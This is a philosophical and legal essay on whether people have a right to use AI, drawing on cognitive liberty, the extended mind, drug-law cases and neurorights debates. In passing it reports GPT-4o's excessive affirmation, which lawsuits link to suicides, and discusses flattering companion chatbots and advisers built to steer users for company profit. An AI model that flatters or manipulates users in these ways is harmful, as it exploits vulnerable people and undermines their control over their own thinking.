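Italy's 2023 ChatGPT block is the best-known natural experiment, though it is now mostly of historical interest. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to bypass internet blocks. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found a more mixed effect. For a short time, less experienced Italians produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did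 worse on routine tasks.

These results suggest a brief disruption rather than a lasting loss of ability. But ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it for their thinking, and many people evidently kept using it despite the ban. A ban today would affect programmers who have worked with AI for years and let it write much of their code.

Controlled experiments have since measured how people perform on their own after using AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with a chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than students with only their books and notes, but did 17 per cent worse than them in an exam without AI. Another group used a version that gave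 hints written with teachers' help and withheld full answers. This group solved 127 per cent more practice problems correctly than the students with only books and notes, and did about as well as them in the exam.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave a random half an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who simply had it write the code.

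People may also lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

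Vold and Hernández-Orallo's definition of an AI extender allowed for users who end up worse off without the system than if they had never had it. The first group of Turkish students fits that description. They could rightly argue that taking the chatbot away just before an exam would harm them more than it would harm anyone else. But the chatbot caused the weakness that would make its removal so harmful, and that is also a good reason to limit how students use it. The version with hints suggests that the limit need not be a ban.

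People may not notice such a weakness in themselves. *Doom Researching* offers a simple model of how this could happen. After each exchange with an AI system, a person's knowledge K changes to K + aS + bE − cO, where S is the effort she puts into drawing ideas together, E is the effort of recalling or explaining them herself, O is the thinking she hands over, and a, b and c are weights. How much she thinks she knows depends on other things, and rises when the answers are fluent, new or reassuring. So her confidence can grow while her knowledge shrinks. The model is a proposal for research, and nobody has estimated its weights. But if it is even roughly right, it gives a further reason not to rely only on users' own accounts of what a system does for them.

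Strong attachment to a system can count both as evidence of integration and as a warning sign. Research presented to the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) reports that long use of brain-computer interfaces can give people a profound sense of being one with the system, but can also lead to overreliance, something close to addiction, and distress when the connection suddenly ends. GPT-4o inspired intense loyalty, but was also the subject of eight lawsuits alleging that its excessive affirmation had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. An automatically generated entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), attributes the model's retirement to those lawsuits and to users' emotional dependence, though OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither.

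The reason a person depends on a system matters. Leggett depended on her implant because it did something her brain had never been able to do, and nothing suggests that it weakened any ability she had. Limiting access to such a device to prevent dependence would make no sense. The students depended on the chatbot partly because it had done their practice for them. Sudden withdrawal does harm in both cases, so both support a claim to advance notice and help. Only the students' kind of dependence is a reason to keep others from starting, or to change the system so that they learn from it.

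Doctors already treat existing and new users differently. They usually take a long-term user off a sedative slowly, but they can refuse to start a new patient on it because it is hard to stop. If regulators applied this approach to AI, they would have reason to act before many people relied on a harmful system, and to phase in any restriction imposed after that. They would also need to make the provider pay for the transition. Otherwise a company could protect a harmful product by making its customers dependent on it.

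## Cognitive liberty as a separate ground for using AI

Cognitive liberty, on some accounts, includes a right to the means of changing one's own mental processes. A patient could appeal to it if a doctor refused to start her on a sedative. The refusal removes nothing from the patient's mind, but she may still object that how she thinks and feels is for her to decide, and that anyone who stops her owes her a good reason. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that many constraints on conversations with AI infringe cognitive liberty.

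People are entitled to shape their own thinking, and that entitlement would mean little if others could freely block the means of doing so. AI systems are now among those means, so anyone who blocks a person's use of them needs a justification. Rupert could accept this argument, because it does not depend on whether the AI system is part of the user's mind. *Converging Cognitive Enhancements* treats external hardware and software as cognitive enhancement simply because they give people abilities far beyond those of an unaided mind. The cognitive liberty argument also covers people who have never used AI, while the argument from the extended mind needed a further premise to cover them.

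The argument from cognitive liberty is weakest where it moves from a freedom to shape one's own thinking to a right to use a particular AI tool. Freedom of movement does not entitle anyone to drive a racing car through a town, since she can take the bus or drive something slower. Similarly, a ban on one model hardly limits a person's freedom to shape her thinking if another model would serve her as well. Her claim is strong only when a ban removes every good means, or the one means that suits her. The claim is also only against interference, so cognitive liberty alone did not entitle GPT-4o's users to have OpenAI keep running it, just as the freedom to educate oneself with books does not oblige a publisher to keep a title in print.

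### From psychedelics to chatbots

The neuroethicist Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire coined the term "cognitive liberty" and founded the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, a non-profit that campaigned against criminal penalties for mind-altering drugs. Sententia divided the idea into two principles. The first is that nobody should compel a person to take psychoactive drugs or use technologies that act directly on the brain, unless that person endangers others. The second is that nobody should prohibit a person from using them, unless that use harms others.

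Psychedelic drugs were the obvious test of cognitive liberty, since people take LSD largely for the mental states it produces. Sententia (2004), in *Neuroethical Considerations*, extended the idea to technologies for improving thinking that combine nanotechnology, biology, computing and cognitive science, and she wanted to leave decisions about them to individuals as far as possible. Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, quotes her 2004 definition, which includes rights to think independently, to use the whole of one's mind and to control one's own brain chemistry. A chatbot alters brain chemistry only as any conversation does, so the case for AI has to rest on the rights to think independently and to use the whole of one's mind.

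The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz turned cognitive liberty into a legal concept. Its main claim, in his words, is "the right to self-determine what is on (and in) one's mind" (quoted in Lawrence, *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, 2025). For Bublitz, this means a right both to use and to refuse technologies that act on the mind. He understands self-determination as rational control over one's own mental states. He and Reinhard Merkel have proposed making it a crime to interfere severely with another person's mind by undermining that control, whether the offender works for a government or a company.

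The emphasis on control matters for AI because people can use it either to shape their thinking or to avoid it. The philosophers Erler and Müller note a common view that a calculator does not improve its user's mathematics, because it removes the need to do any (Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*). Someone who argues with a chatbot about her essay is shaping her thinking in Bublitz's sense, while someone who orders a finished essay mostly avoids thinking about it. She may be free to delegate the essay, but that is a more ordinary freedom, like the freedom to hire an accountant, which governments already limit by regulating accountants.

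Nita Farahany applied cognitive liberty to generative AI in *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI* (2023), where she defines it as a right to self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. It includes a right to obtain and use "technologies that change our brains" and a right against unwanted interference with mental privacy and freedom of thought. According to Judicature's *The Battle for Your Brain*, she wants an international right to cognitive liberty.

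It is unclear how much AI the phrase "technologies that change our brains" covers. On a narrow reading, it means drugs, implants and brain stimulation, but not chatbots. Learning anything changes the brain, though, so on a broad reading it covers every chatbot, textbook and musical instrument. The broad reading fits an essay about GPT-4 better, but the right would then cover almost anything interesting a person does, and it could not strongly protect all of that.

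### Blitz and the freedom to shape one's mind

Blitz's *Freedom of Thought for the Extended Mind* (2010) is the fullest attempt to ground such a right in existing law. Blitz, a law professor, argues that freedom of thought under the US Constitution limits how far officials may restrict technologies that enhance thinking.

He starts from the Supreme Court's language. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), a case about a man who kept obscene films at home, the Court wrote that giving government the power "to control men's minds" is contrary to the country's whole constitutional heritage. It has also called freedom of mind a broader concept than freedom of speech. But the Court has never clearly defined this freedom, and one could read it as protecting thoughts only when someone expresses them in speech or religious practice.

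Blitz tests whether freedom of thought protects anything beyond speech and worship by considering rules that restrict thinking but leave both of those alone. His examples are limits on psychiatric medicines that people take to overcome shyness or concentrate better, and on neurofeedback devices, which show a person her own brain activity so that she can learn to change it. If banning these seems to intrude on freedom of thought even though people could still speak and worship as they pleased, then that freedom must cover more than speech and worship.

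According to Lawrence's summary, Blitz defends a right to mental autonomy that protects how people shape their minds as well as how they use them. People already shape their minds with books, conversations, software and games, and the Constitution generally leaves them free to do so. Blitz sees changing one's thinking biologically as another form of the same power, which the Constitution gives to individuals rather than officials.

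The extended mind thesis supports the comparison between outside aids and the brain. If thinking already takes place partly in notebooks and computers, the skull is a poor place to draw a constitutional boundary. Levy argued similarly in ethics. But Blitz's comparison does not depend on the thesis. It requires only that a book and a pill can both change how a person thinks, and that they can have the same reasons for wanting the change.

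AI is in one way an easier case than those Blitz wrote about. His most disputed step was to argue from software to medicine. A chatbot is software, so a defender of AI use can start from the freedom to use software, which Blitz treats as settled, and skip that step. The comparison with books is limited, however, because AI can also take actions, such as booking a flight or breaking into a computer.

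The extended mind thesis matters more to the claim that a person's notes and devices should be protected as thought itself, not only as a means to thought. Blitz (2021) describes constitutional rights partly as a barrier that keeps the state out of areas reserved for autonomy or privacy. One could use Clark and Chalmers to extend that barrier to Otto's notebook. However, Blitz accepts that protection is no longer absolute once thinking expands outward. So even if an AI system is part of its user's mind, she does not gain the protection that the law gives to a thought she keeps to herself.

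In *Cognitive Enhancement and American Constitutional Law* (2021), Blitz gives two reasons why courts might reject a right to enhancement drugs. First, the law has traditionally treated drugs differently from books, and judges may give that history more weight than any similarity in what the two do. This helps the case for a right to use AI, which most people would consider closer to books. Second, judges may find it hard to separate the safety of a drug, which government may regulate, from the liberty to alter one's own mind, which it may not.

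A drug that sharpens a person's attention may also strain her heart, and a regulator cannot restrict one effect without the other. Powerful models raise the same difficulty, because a model that can teach chemistry to a student might also help a poisoner. But unlike with a drug, developers can sometimes separate the two uses by making the model refuse the poisoner and answer the student. Where that works, a court could more easily ask for a narrow restriction instead of a ban.

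### Inner thought and outward conduct

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, lets governments restrict how people manifest a religion or belief only if the restriction is set out in law and is necessary to protect, for example, public safety, health or other people's rights. The Covenant allows no restriction on what people think or believe. Kant similarly held that law applies only to external actions.

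In *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, the philosopher J. Adam Carter (2020) follows the lawyer Susie Alegre in listing what the absolute part contains: rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to have them manipulated and not to be penalized for them. None of these is a right to any particular tool. But Carter also notes that someone could indirectly control a mathematician's thoughts by taking away her pencil and paper, so that she never reaches the result she would have come to believe.

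Three uses of AI show how far the inner protection might reach.

In the first case, a woman in a strict religious community spends her evenings drafting with a chatbot to work out whether she still believes. She shows the drafts to nobody. If the government punished her for what she had typed, or made the company hand over her drafts to find out what she believed, it would be attacking the inner freedom, even though the words were on a company's server. Carter would reach this result through the extended mind, since a right not to reveal one's thoughts would then cover thoughts stored outside the head. But the government's aim settles the case without that thesis, because officials who read a diary to learn what its owner believes are targeting her beliefs, whether or not the diary is part of her mind.

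The case would be different if a regulator closed the chatbot to everybody for a month because of a security flaw. She would lose a good way to think about her faith, and she may have a legitimate complaint, but nobody would be trying to control what she concludes. An absolute right to every tool for thinking would be unworkable, because schools could never ban calculators from an exam and prison officers could never take a phone. No public interest can justify punishing her for what she drafts in private, which belongs on the inner side, but her access to the chatbot is on the outer side, where it is also protected but can be limited. A rule that stopped chatbots from discussing religious doubt would affect both sides, because it would restrict the tool in order to restrict the thought.

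Suppose someone asks a chatbot for instructions, whether for mending a boiler or growing a dangerous virus. His curiosity is a form of thought, but the answer comes from outside him and may give him a new ability to harm people. Human-rights law treats seeking and receiving information as part of freedom of expression, which governments may restrict for sufficiently strong reasons. A rule that requires the chatbot to refuse denies him some help but does not restrict his thoughts. A rule that requires the company to report him to the police for asking is harder to defend, because it comes close to penalising him for his thoughts. He may be a novelist, and the question may be the only evidence against him.

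Sending an AI agent to act is outward conduct, and it would be even if the agent were part of its user's mind. An agent that emails a landlord, sells shares or tests a hospital's network for weaknesses affects people who had no part in the decision. Carter describes a French dentist, Thibault, who in 2019 walked for the first time in two years in a suit that he controlled through implants on his brain. The suit moved when he thought about moving. If he had walked it into someone's car, that would still have been outward conduct, even though he controlled the suit by thought.

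Some tasks for agents are closer to the first case. An agent that spends the night reading its user's own notes and writing her a summary affects nobody else. She may have handed over most of the thinking, but a government would still need a reason to stop her, and it could not cite harm to a third party. What the agent does matters more to the case for restriction than how long or how independently it works.

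### How drug users have fared in court

No high court has had to decide whether cognitive liberty protects the use of a chatbot. The closest precedents come from half a century of litigation over drugs, and they give little support for such a right.

American challengers to drug laws won some early cases. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court held that a state may not make the condition of drug addiction a crime, though states could still punish the acts of using or possessing drugs. A California court allowed Native American groups to use peyote in worship. According to Harvard Law School's *At Petrie-Flom book talk, panelists discuss possible paths for drug reform*, Alaska's supreme court ruled in 1975 that people could lawfully use small amounts of marijuana at home. In 1978, the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe argued that drug prohibitions amounted to thought control.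 By 1980, however, federal appeals courts had turned against such claims.

Later challengers did little better. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports that apart from a few state supreme courts, judges largely refused to extend rights of bodily autonomy to illicit drugs. When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Justice Samuel Alito warned in the majority opinion that a broad enough idea of autonomy could also justify a right to use illicit drugs. Reason's *Drug Policy* recounts that Alito thought such a right obviously lacked deep roots in history. A judge who reasons this way would have trouble finding such roots for a right to use a language model.

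Casey Hardison, a defendant in an English court, made the claim about cognitive liberty more directly. Charged with producing LSD and DMT, among other offences, he argued that control over one's own inner environment is the core of freedom. He relied on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of thought. The courts rejected his defence, relying in part on an earlier case about a religious cannabis user, and sentenced him to twenty years in prison, of which he served nine. In *Appeal to House of Lords* (2006), his petition to the country's highest court, Hardison complained that the judges in the cannabis case had drawn inferences from the United Kingdom's membership of the UN drug treaties.

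Legal scholars disagree about why such claims failed. Lawrence reads law professor David Pozen's history of the American cases, *The Constitution of the War on Drugs*, as showing that promising early arguments failed largely for trivial reasons, such as points that lawyers forgot to raise. *Constitutional Failure*, a review of the same book, instead attributes the failures to conservative courts, which narrowed constitutional protections generally and left drug users little to invoke. If Lawrence is right, better lawyers might get better results for AI users, but if the review is right, AI users would also have few protections to invoke.

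Some scholars still think that drug laws violate freedom of thought. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Psychedelics & Drug Policy* (2026) cites Mason Marks's argument that these laws moderate thought based on its content, because governments accept some altered states of mind as therapeutic and reject others. Marks also holds that government interferes with a right to receive information when it restricts technologies that help people communicate with themselves. He had psychedelics in mind, but that description also fits the woman drafting at night fairly well.

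Pozen has given up on cognitive liberty as a legal strategy. In a paper with Jeremy Kessler, he calls its prospects in court "dim" (the abstract appears in Balkinization's *Two Paths to Drug Reform*, 2026). Kessler and Pozen object that cognitive liberty would protect almost any choice to seek a mind-altering experience, however stupefying, and that it fits no test American judges already apply. They propose to protect "epistemic discovery" instead, meaning the ways people gain and share knowledge. Judges could then use familiar tests for rules that burden the flow of information without targeting its content. Kessler and Pozen intend this protection to cover AI.

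Their proposal would suit AI better than it suits most drugs. People who take psychedelics often report learning something, but a court would find this hard to check, whereas few people would dispute that people learn from chatbots. The proposal would also distinguish between uses of AI that cognitive liberty treats alike. A student who asks a model to explain a proof is clearly seeking knowledge, but someone who wants a companion may not be. The person who wants a companion would then lose the strongest protection, even though the companion may matter more to them than the proof does to the student.

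The drug cases are also an imperfect guide because judges who upheld drug laws were usually thinking of addiction, overdose and crime, and could point to treaties that required the prohibition. Most uses of AI carry no comparable danger, and no treaty forbids them. But the drug users lost even when they used small amounts in private and harmed nobody else. Courts did not accept that an activity deserves constitutional protection simply because it changes how a person thinks, and an AI user who makes only that argument should expect to lose too.

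### Freedom from influence

Farahany pairs a right to use mind-changing technologies with a right against unwanted influence on one's mind. Crutchfield argues that the second right must be weak, drawing on a problem in libertarian theories of property. If a man cooks with his windows open, the smell may drift into the house next door. If his neighbour has a strict right against anything entering her property, he cannot use his own kitchen as he likes. Rights that protect everyone's freedom too strongly then leave nobody free to do anything, a problem that critics of libertarianism call hog-tying.

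Crutchfield thinks the same is true of minds. People often influence one another in ways that nobody consents to. Describing the same public health measure in different words changes what people choose, and a picture's frame changes how its colours look. If a right against influence ruled out all of this, we could hardly speak to each other. But if the right allows all of it, then it also allows brain stimulators and persuasive machines, unless we can say what makes those different.

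Most of Crutchfield's paper examines and rejects proposals for that difference. One is that wrongful influence bypasses a person's reason, but the wording of a survey question does too. Another is that it involves trickery, but compulsory brain treatment for prisoners involves none. A third is that its effects are irreversible, but some drugs wear off, while a person whom others have exploited may never trust anyone again. Crutchfield grants that a large difference in effect would matter morally, but doubts that technological influence always has larger effects than ordinary influence.

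Two conditions that each fail alone may work together. Carter proposes that someone violates a person's freedom of thought if they cause her to acquire a belief or desire in a way that bypasses her faculties and leaves her unable to give it up easily. A survey's wording may bypass a respondent's reason, but she can usually reconsider once somebody shows her the other wording. The exploited person cannot easily recover her trust, but she lost it by drawing a conclusion from what happened to her. A belief secretly implanted through a brain interface meets both conditions. Carter offers this as one sufficient test of manipulation and allows that there may be other kinds, so it does not fully answer Crutchfield, but it does show that we need not give up on all the criteria because each fails alone.

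Bublitz replies more generally that one person's freedom of thought has to be balanced against another's freedom to speak. Crutchfield finds this unhelpful because the question is where that balance should fall. This is a fair criticism of a theory, but laws often strike such balances without settling the theory. For example, a town can ban a nightclub from playing music at three in the morning without first finding a principle that separates noise from conversation.

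The hog-tying argument does not undermine the right to use AI. Crutchfield says of mind-changing technologies generally that, for all the argument shows, people should be free to use an available one if nobody else gets hurt. The argument does help to show where that freedom ends. A campaigner who uses a model to think through her own position is shaping her own mind. If she uses it to send each of ten thousand voters a message fitted to his fears, she is trying to shape their minds. Cognitive liberty gives her no special claim to do that, so she would have to rely on her freedom of speech.

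The protection against influence matters more when the influence comes from the AI system itself. Farahany tried GPT-4 on summaries and philosophical puzzles and found it useful, but it also made up facts, and she concluded that users must watch how its answers affect their thinking. She calls for rights against mental manipulation and for tools that detect factual distortions and make the effects of machine-generated content easier to see. Erler and Müller warn that a company could build an AI adviser to steer people towards choices that profit the company. They also discuss headbands that measure brain activity, which some Chinese schools have tried as a way to monitor pupils' attention, and note that employers might pressure workers to wear such devices. Cognitive liberty includes a worker's choice to refuse such a device as well as the choice to use one.

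So the same right can support both a restriction and an objection to it. Suppose a regulator orders a company to make its companion chatbot less flattering, because the flattery keeps lonely people talking for hours. A user who did not realise this was happening has gained some control over her own mind. But another user who knew, enjoyed it and could have stopped at any time can complain that the regulator has decided for her what sort of conversation is good. The company could meet both concerns by telling users how the chatbot works and letting them choose how it talks to them. That would not be enough for someone who knows and still cannot stop, and Bublitz's idea of rational control favours stepping in to help her.

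### Reasons strong enough to restrict a protected freedom

Lawrence, who teaches law at Emory University, accepts that claims to cognitive liberty are serious but thinks its defenders have argued about which activities the right covers and said little about when government may restrict those activities. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law, that would depend on whether the government has a compelling interest and has tailored the restriction narrowly to it.

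He thinks that working out those interests could help people who claim the right. Judges who hear that a patient has a right to take a psychedelic during therapy will wonder whether everyone now has a right to take any drug for any purpose. They will deny the right if that is the only way to avoid this result, but they can recognise it if they already know which reasons would justify limits. Similarly, a court will be more willing to protect private drafting with AI if doing so does not commit it to protecting the man with the virus.

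American courts have already accepted several interests that might justify limits on cognitive liberty, including protecting children's physical and psychological well-being, protecting public health, preventing addiction, preserving the peace and privacy of the home, and promoting public safety. Lawrence expects judges to look to these interests first, but he does not claim that any of them would always defeat a claim to cognitive liberty, and he raises five questions about their scope.

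Courts let governments protect young people because their minds are still developing. A state might therefore argue that this power lasts until the brain matures at about twenty-five, which would let it keep many adults away from AI companions. A court that looked to history would probably set the limit at eighteen or earlier.

Lawrence also asks whether the same reasoning covers vulnerable adults. Judges have justified protecting children by arguing that children lack the competence to protect themselves, and some adults, perhaps including Helen, lack it too. Lawrence suggests that the state might also have an interest in making sure that all adults give informed consent before they try something with lasting effects on the mind. He leaves open whether clicking to accept a list of terms would be enough, or whether the company would have to explain the risks as a doctor does before an operation.

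His third question is whether the interest in preventing addiction is limited to drugs. Courts have long denied gambling the protection of free speech, even though much of it is expressive, and Lawrence wonders whether they were in effect responding to its addictiveness. If so, states might have similar power over social media. Addictive AI companions would be an obvious next candidate for regulation.

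It is also unclear who should decide what counts as psychological harm. If only conditions listed in the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis count, legislators will often act too late. The manual listed neither gambling addiction nor tobacco addiction before 1980, so under this rule a state in the 1970s could not have used either to justify a law, however many people it harmed. Dependence on chatbots is a recent problem, and a government might have to wait years for a diagnosis. But if legislators need no medical evidence, they could call any habit they dislike a harm.

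The last question could make the others unnecessary. If protecting public health includes protecting the whole population from psychological harm, states need not show that the people affected are children or addicts. Some precedents are broad enough to support that reading. But federal courts have grown more sceptical of public health powers since the Covid pandemic, and may limit them to something like an epidemic. Lawrence thinks a state might then have to show that a product threatens to cause an epidemic of addiction.

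Lawrence also worries about a right that is too strong. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract, and for decades courts used similar reasoning against laws that protected workers. Lawrence fears a "cognitive Lochnerism", in which judges strike down rules that people need against powerful companies. AI providers would have a strong incentive to encourage it. A company that wanted to keep an addictive feature could claim to be defending its users' minds, much as employers once defended bakers' freedom to work long hours.

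Most of Lawrence's questions concern harm to the person who uses the technology, and the argument from cognitive liberty is strongest there. An adult who understands the risks of a chatbot can reasonably say that her mind is hers to risk. This argument is much weaker against a rule that protects other people. Sententia's principle does not cover conduct that harms others, and Lawrence lists public safety among the interests that courts already accept. Cognitive liberty does not settle how likely or how serious the harm must be before a government may act, which is usually what people disagree about with the most powerful models.

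## The objection that rights are being multiplied

Someone could agree that Helen has a strong claim to her glasses, and that adults should be free to think with chatbots, and still oppose declaring a right to AI. The usual reason is the fear of rights inflation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* explains as the devaluation of human rights by "too much bad human rights currency." Campaigners want their causes to become rights because governments are supposed to put rights ahead of ordinary political aims, but governments can't do that if every important thing is a right. Reglitz (2024), in *Human Rights as Protections of a Minimally Decent Human Life*, mentions proposals for human rights to land, friendship, a happy life and sexual pleasure. OpenGlobalRights' *Saving human rights* replies to such campaigns that sympathy for a worthy cause is not enough reason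 to make it an international norm.

A new right can also take money from existing ones. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that a country spends about the same on each of nine rights. If it adds a tenth without spending more overall, each of the nine gets about ten per cent less. A right that only forbids interference may cost little, but it can still conflict with other rights and interests. Bublitz (2022) warns in *Novel Neurorights* that strong protection for mental privacy could make it harder for courts to obtain evidence. A strong right to use an AI companion could similarly obstruct rules that protect its users from manipulation.

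Bublitz adds that constitutional and human rights exist to limit what a majority may decide. If a constitution protected the use of AI, judges would settle many disputes about dangerous models that legislators now settle. This is especially a problem for a technology that changes every few months, because constitutions are hard to amend. A right to compute in an ordinary statute, like Montana's, is less of a problem because a later legislature can repeal it.

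OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights "inflation"* distinguishes three complaints: that international bodies create too many rights, that they stretch existing rights beyond their intended meaning, and that people apply human rights to too many areas of life. The argument from the extended mind is mainly open to the second. Up to step 5, it can rely on the right to mental integrity, which is already in the EU Charter, and requires only that this right protect Helen's glasses as well as her brain. The right to acquire AI in step 6 would be a new right.

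A warning about rights inflation is not enough to determine which rights to leave out. Jeremy Bentham dismissed the rights in the French Declaration of 1789 as "nonsense upon stilts", and Bublitz concedes that this verdict has not aged well. Critics therefore need a test that distinguishes good candidates from bad ones.

### Tests for a new right

The legal scholar Philip Alston proposed in 1984 that the United Nations apply quality control before proclaiming new rights. Bublitz takes several criteria from him, including that a right should reflect a fundamentally important value, matter in societies with very different values, and be able to attract wide international agreement. It should also be consistent with existing human rights law without repeating it, and precise enough to show who owes what to whom. A bare "right to use AI" isn't precise enough, because it doesn't say which systems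 it covers, or whether it binds only governments or also a company that wants to retire a model.

The philosopher James Griffin bases human rights on normative agency, the ability to form an idea of a worthwhile life and to revise and pursue it. He treats agency as a threshold, above which all competent adults have the same rights. People do use chatbots to work out what they want, which is part of normative agency, but a lawyer who reasons better with AI was already a full agent without it. Griffin's account may protect her liberty to choose a life in which she uses AI, but it gives no special weight to the improvement in her reasoning. Helen, by contrast, may need her glasses to pursue a life of her own at all. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* objects that agency cannot explain every human right, since some, such as equal pay for equal work, seem to be about fairness. A right to AI could therefore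 fail Griffin's test and still have some other basis.

The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that an interest grounds a right only if it is strong enough to impose duties on other people. Many widespread and important interests fail this test. Most people have an interest in being romantically in love, for example, but nobody has a duty to fall in love with them. Reglitz applies a similar test, from Joseph Raz, to the newest iPhone, which nobody has a duty to provide. On this test, a subscriber who preferred GPT-4o may have had a real interest in keeping it without having a right to it. Leggett's interest in her implant was much stronger, and the people who had put it in her head were the obvious candidates to owe her a duty.

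James Nickel tests proposed human rights against several conditions rather than one. The right must protect something very important against a common threat, anything weaker than a right must be inadequate, the duties must not be too burdensome, and most countries must be able to carry them out. In *Poverty and Rights*, Nickel (2005) judges importance by whether people can have and lead a minimally good life, free from severe cruelty and severe unfairness. He therefore accepts rights to subsistence, basic health care and basic education, but rejects the European Social Charter's rights to vocational guidance and annual paid holidays. He would vote for these benefits in a rich country, but does not think a country violates human rights by failing to provide them.

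### The dispute over neurorights

Lawyers and neuroscientists have already had much of this argument over proposed rights to protect the brain. The Neurorights Initiative, led by Rafael Yuste at Columbia University, campaigns for rights to personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental augmentation and protection from algorithmic bias. Chile's legislature amended the constitution, apparently on the initiative's advice. Bublitz concludes that none of the five proposed rights meets Alston's criteria, and wants the lobbying to stop.

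Bublitz argues that some of the proposals repeat existing law. The general right to privacy already covers mental privacy, just as it covers the privacy of a bedroom. Other proposals are unclear, such as the one on mental augmentation, which could require access for everyone or only equal access. People in different cultures also reasonably disagree about enhancement, which he considers a reason to let countries try different rules.

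The proposed right to personal identity could even work against extended minds. The proposal calls for limits on technology that disrupts the sense of self, and includes a warning that networked devices could blur the line between a person's consciousness and outside inputs. Bublitz, with Clark and Chalmers in mind, asks whether smartphones already blur that line. He also asks whether the right would prohibit people from blending with technology, which would make it more of a duty than a right. A strict version might prevent Helen from using the glasses she relies on.

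Defenders of neurorights answer that new technologies create new opportunities for misuse. *NeuroRights* reports that they compare their proposals to the rights that emerged in response to the internet. Bublitz replies that lawmakers wrote human rights in abstract terms to cover unforeseen cases, and that courts and treaty bodies keep developing them. A European Parliament report of July 2024 also warned against rights inflation and prioritized enforcing existing rights over creating new ones. A middle position would add a right only where existing guarantees fall short.

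The defenders are right that waiting for courts to develop the law can leave people uncertain for years. Helen cannot know today whether a judge would extend the right to mental integrity to her glasses. But a short law about assistive devices would make her legal position clearer than a broad declaration about identity or free will, and she could rely on it sooner.

Philosophers have also struggled to distinguish mental rights from one another. Some define mental integrity as control over one's mental states, which makes it almost the same as cognitive liberty, and others include mental privacy in it. Cassinadri separates the rights by the kind of wrong involved. A hacker who damages someone's brain by overstimulating an implant, while knowing nothing about her, violates her cognitive liberty and mental integrity but not her mental privacy. A spy who takes the device that controls the implant,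 and gains access to her data, violates her cognitive liberty and mental privacy. He violates her mental integrity only if she goes without the device long enough to suffer harm. Psychological continuity concerns changes to someone's personality or sense of who she is. Cassinadri finds that the removal of Leggett's implant violated all of these rights except mental privacy, because nobody read her data without permission.

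These distinctions are useful for AI because a company that reads Helen's records, one that steers her towards certain shops and one that switches off her glasses do her different kinds of harm, and each harm needs a different remedy. But that does not mean the law needs a separate right for each. On Cassinadri's account, violating any of the other rights also violates cognitive liberty, so they look more like parts of one right than independent additions. He treats them as moral rights and leaves open whether human rights law should add them.

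*Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* proposes to protect mental integrity and cognitive liberty without creating new human rights. In the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, someone has a privilege to do something if she has no duty not to do it, whereas a claim puts someone else under a duty. A mere privilege to use AI would mean that a user does nothing wrong by using it. This is less than opponents of restrictions want, because it would not oblige a company or government to keep AI available.

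### Three possible rights to AI

Nickel's conditions give different results for three possible rights: a right to keep an assistive system that has become part of how someone thinks, as Helen's glasses have; a right to use publicly available AI; and a right to run any model at all.

Helen's interest in keeping her glasses is clearly important enough to ground a right, since losing them would threaten her safety and her ability to lead her own life. General-purpose AI is a harder case, because plenty of people still have good lives without a chatbot. That could change if employers, schools and public offices came to assume that everyone had one. The interest in being free to run any model whatsoever is weak. Someone may have good reasons to run a model on her own computer, such as keeping her notes private or not depending on a company, but a harmless model would usually serve those purposes.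 A right to run any model would add only the ability to use forbidden ones.

Helen also faces a common threat, though it comes mainly from companies. Limitless withdrew its service from several countries, and NeuroVista ran out of money. Bans on the general public's use of AI are a less familiar threat, and Italy's block on ChatGPT lasted only about four weeks. High prices may keep more people from using AI, but a claim against interference doesn't address prices. For someone who wants to run any model, every law against a dangerous model would be a threat.

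Nickel raises the question of weaker norms when he discusses poverty, asking whether families and charities could do enough without a right to assistance. He thinks they would leave too many people out, because some have no family to help them and donors may prefer other causes. Voluntary promises from the makers of glasses would be similarly unreliable, since a bankrupt company cannot keep them. Helen needs duties that someone can enforce, but an ordinary law on assistive devices could create them. For generally available AI, competition between providers and a duty on officials to give reasons for restrictions might be enough. For dangerous models, a government could license researchers who have a good reason to use them.

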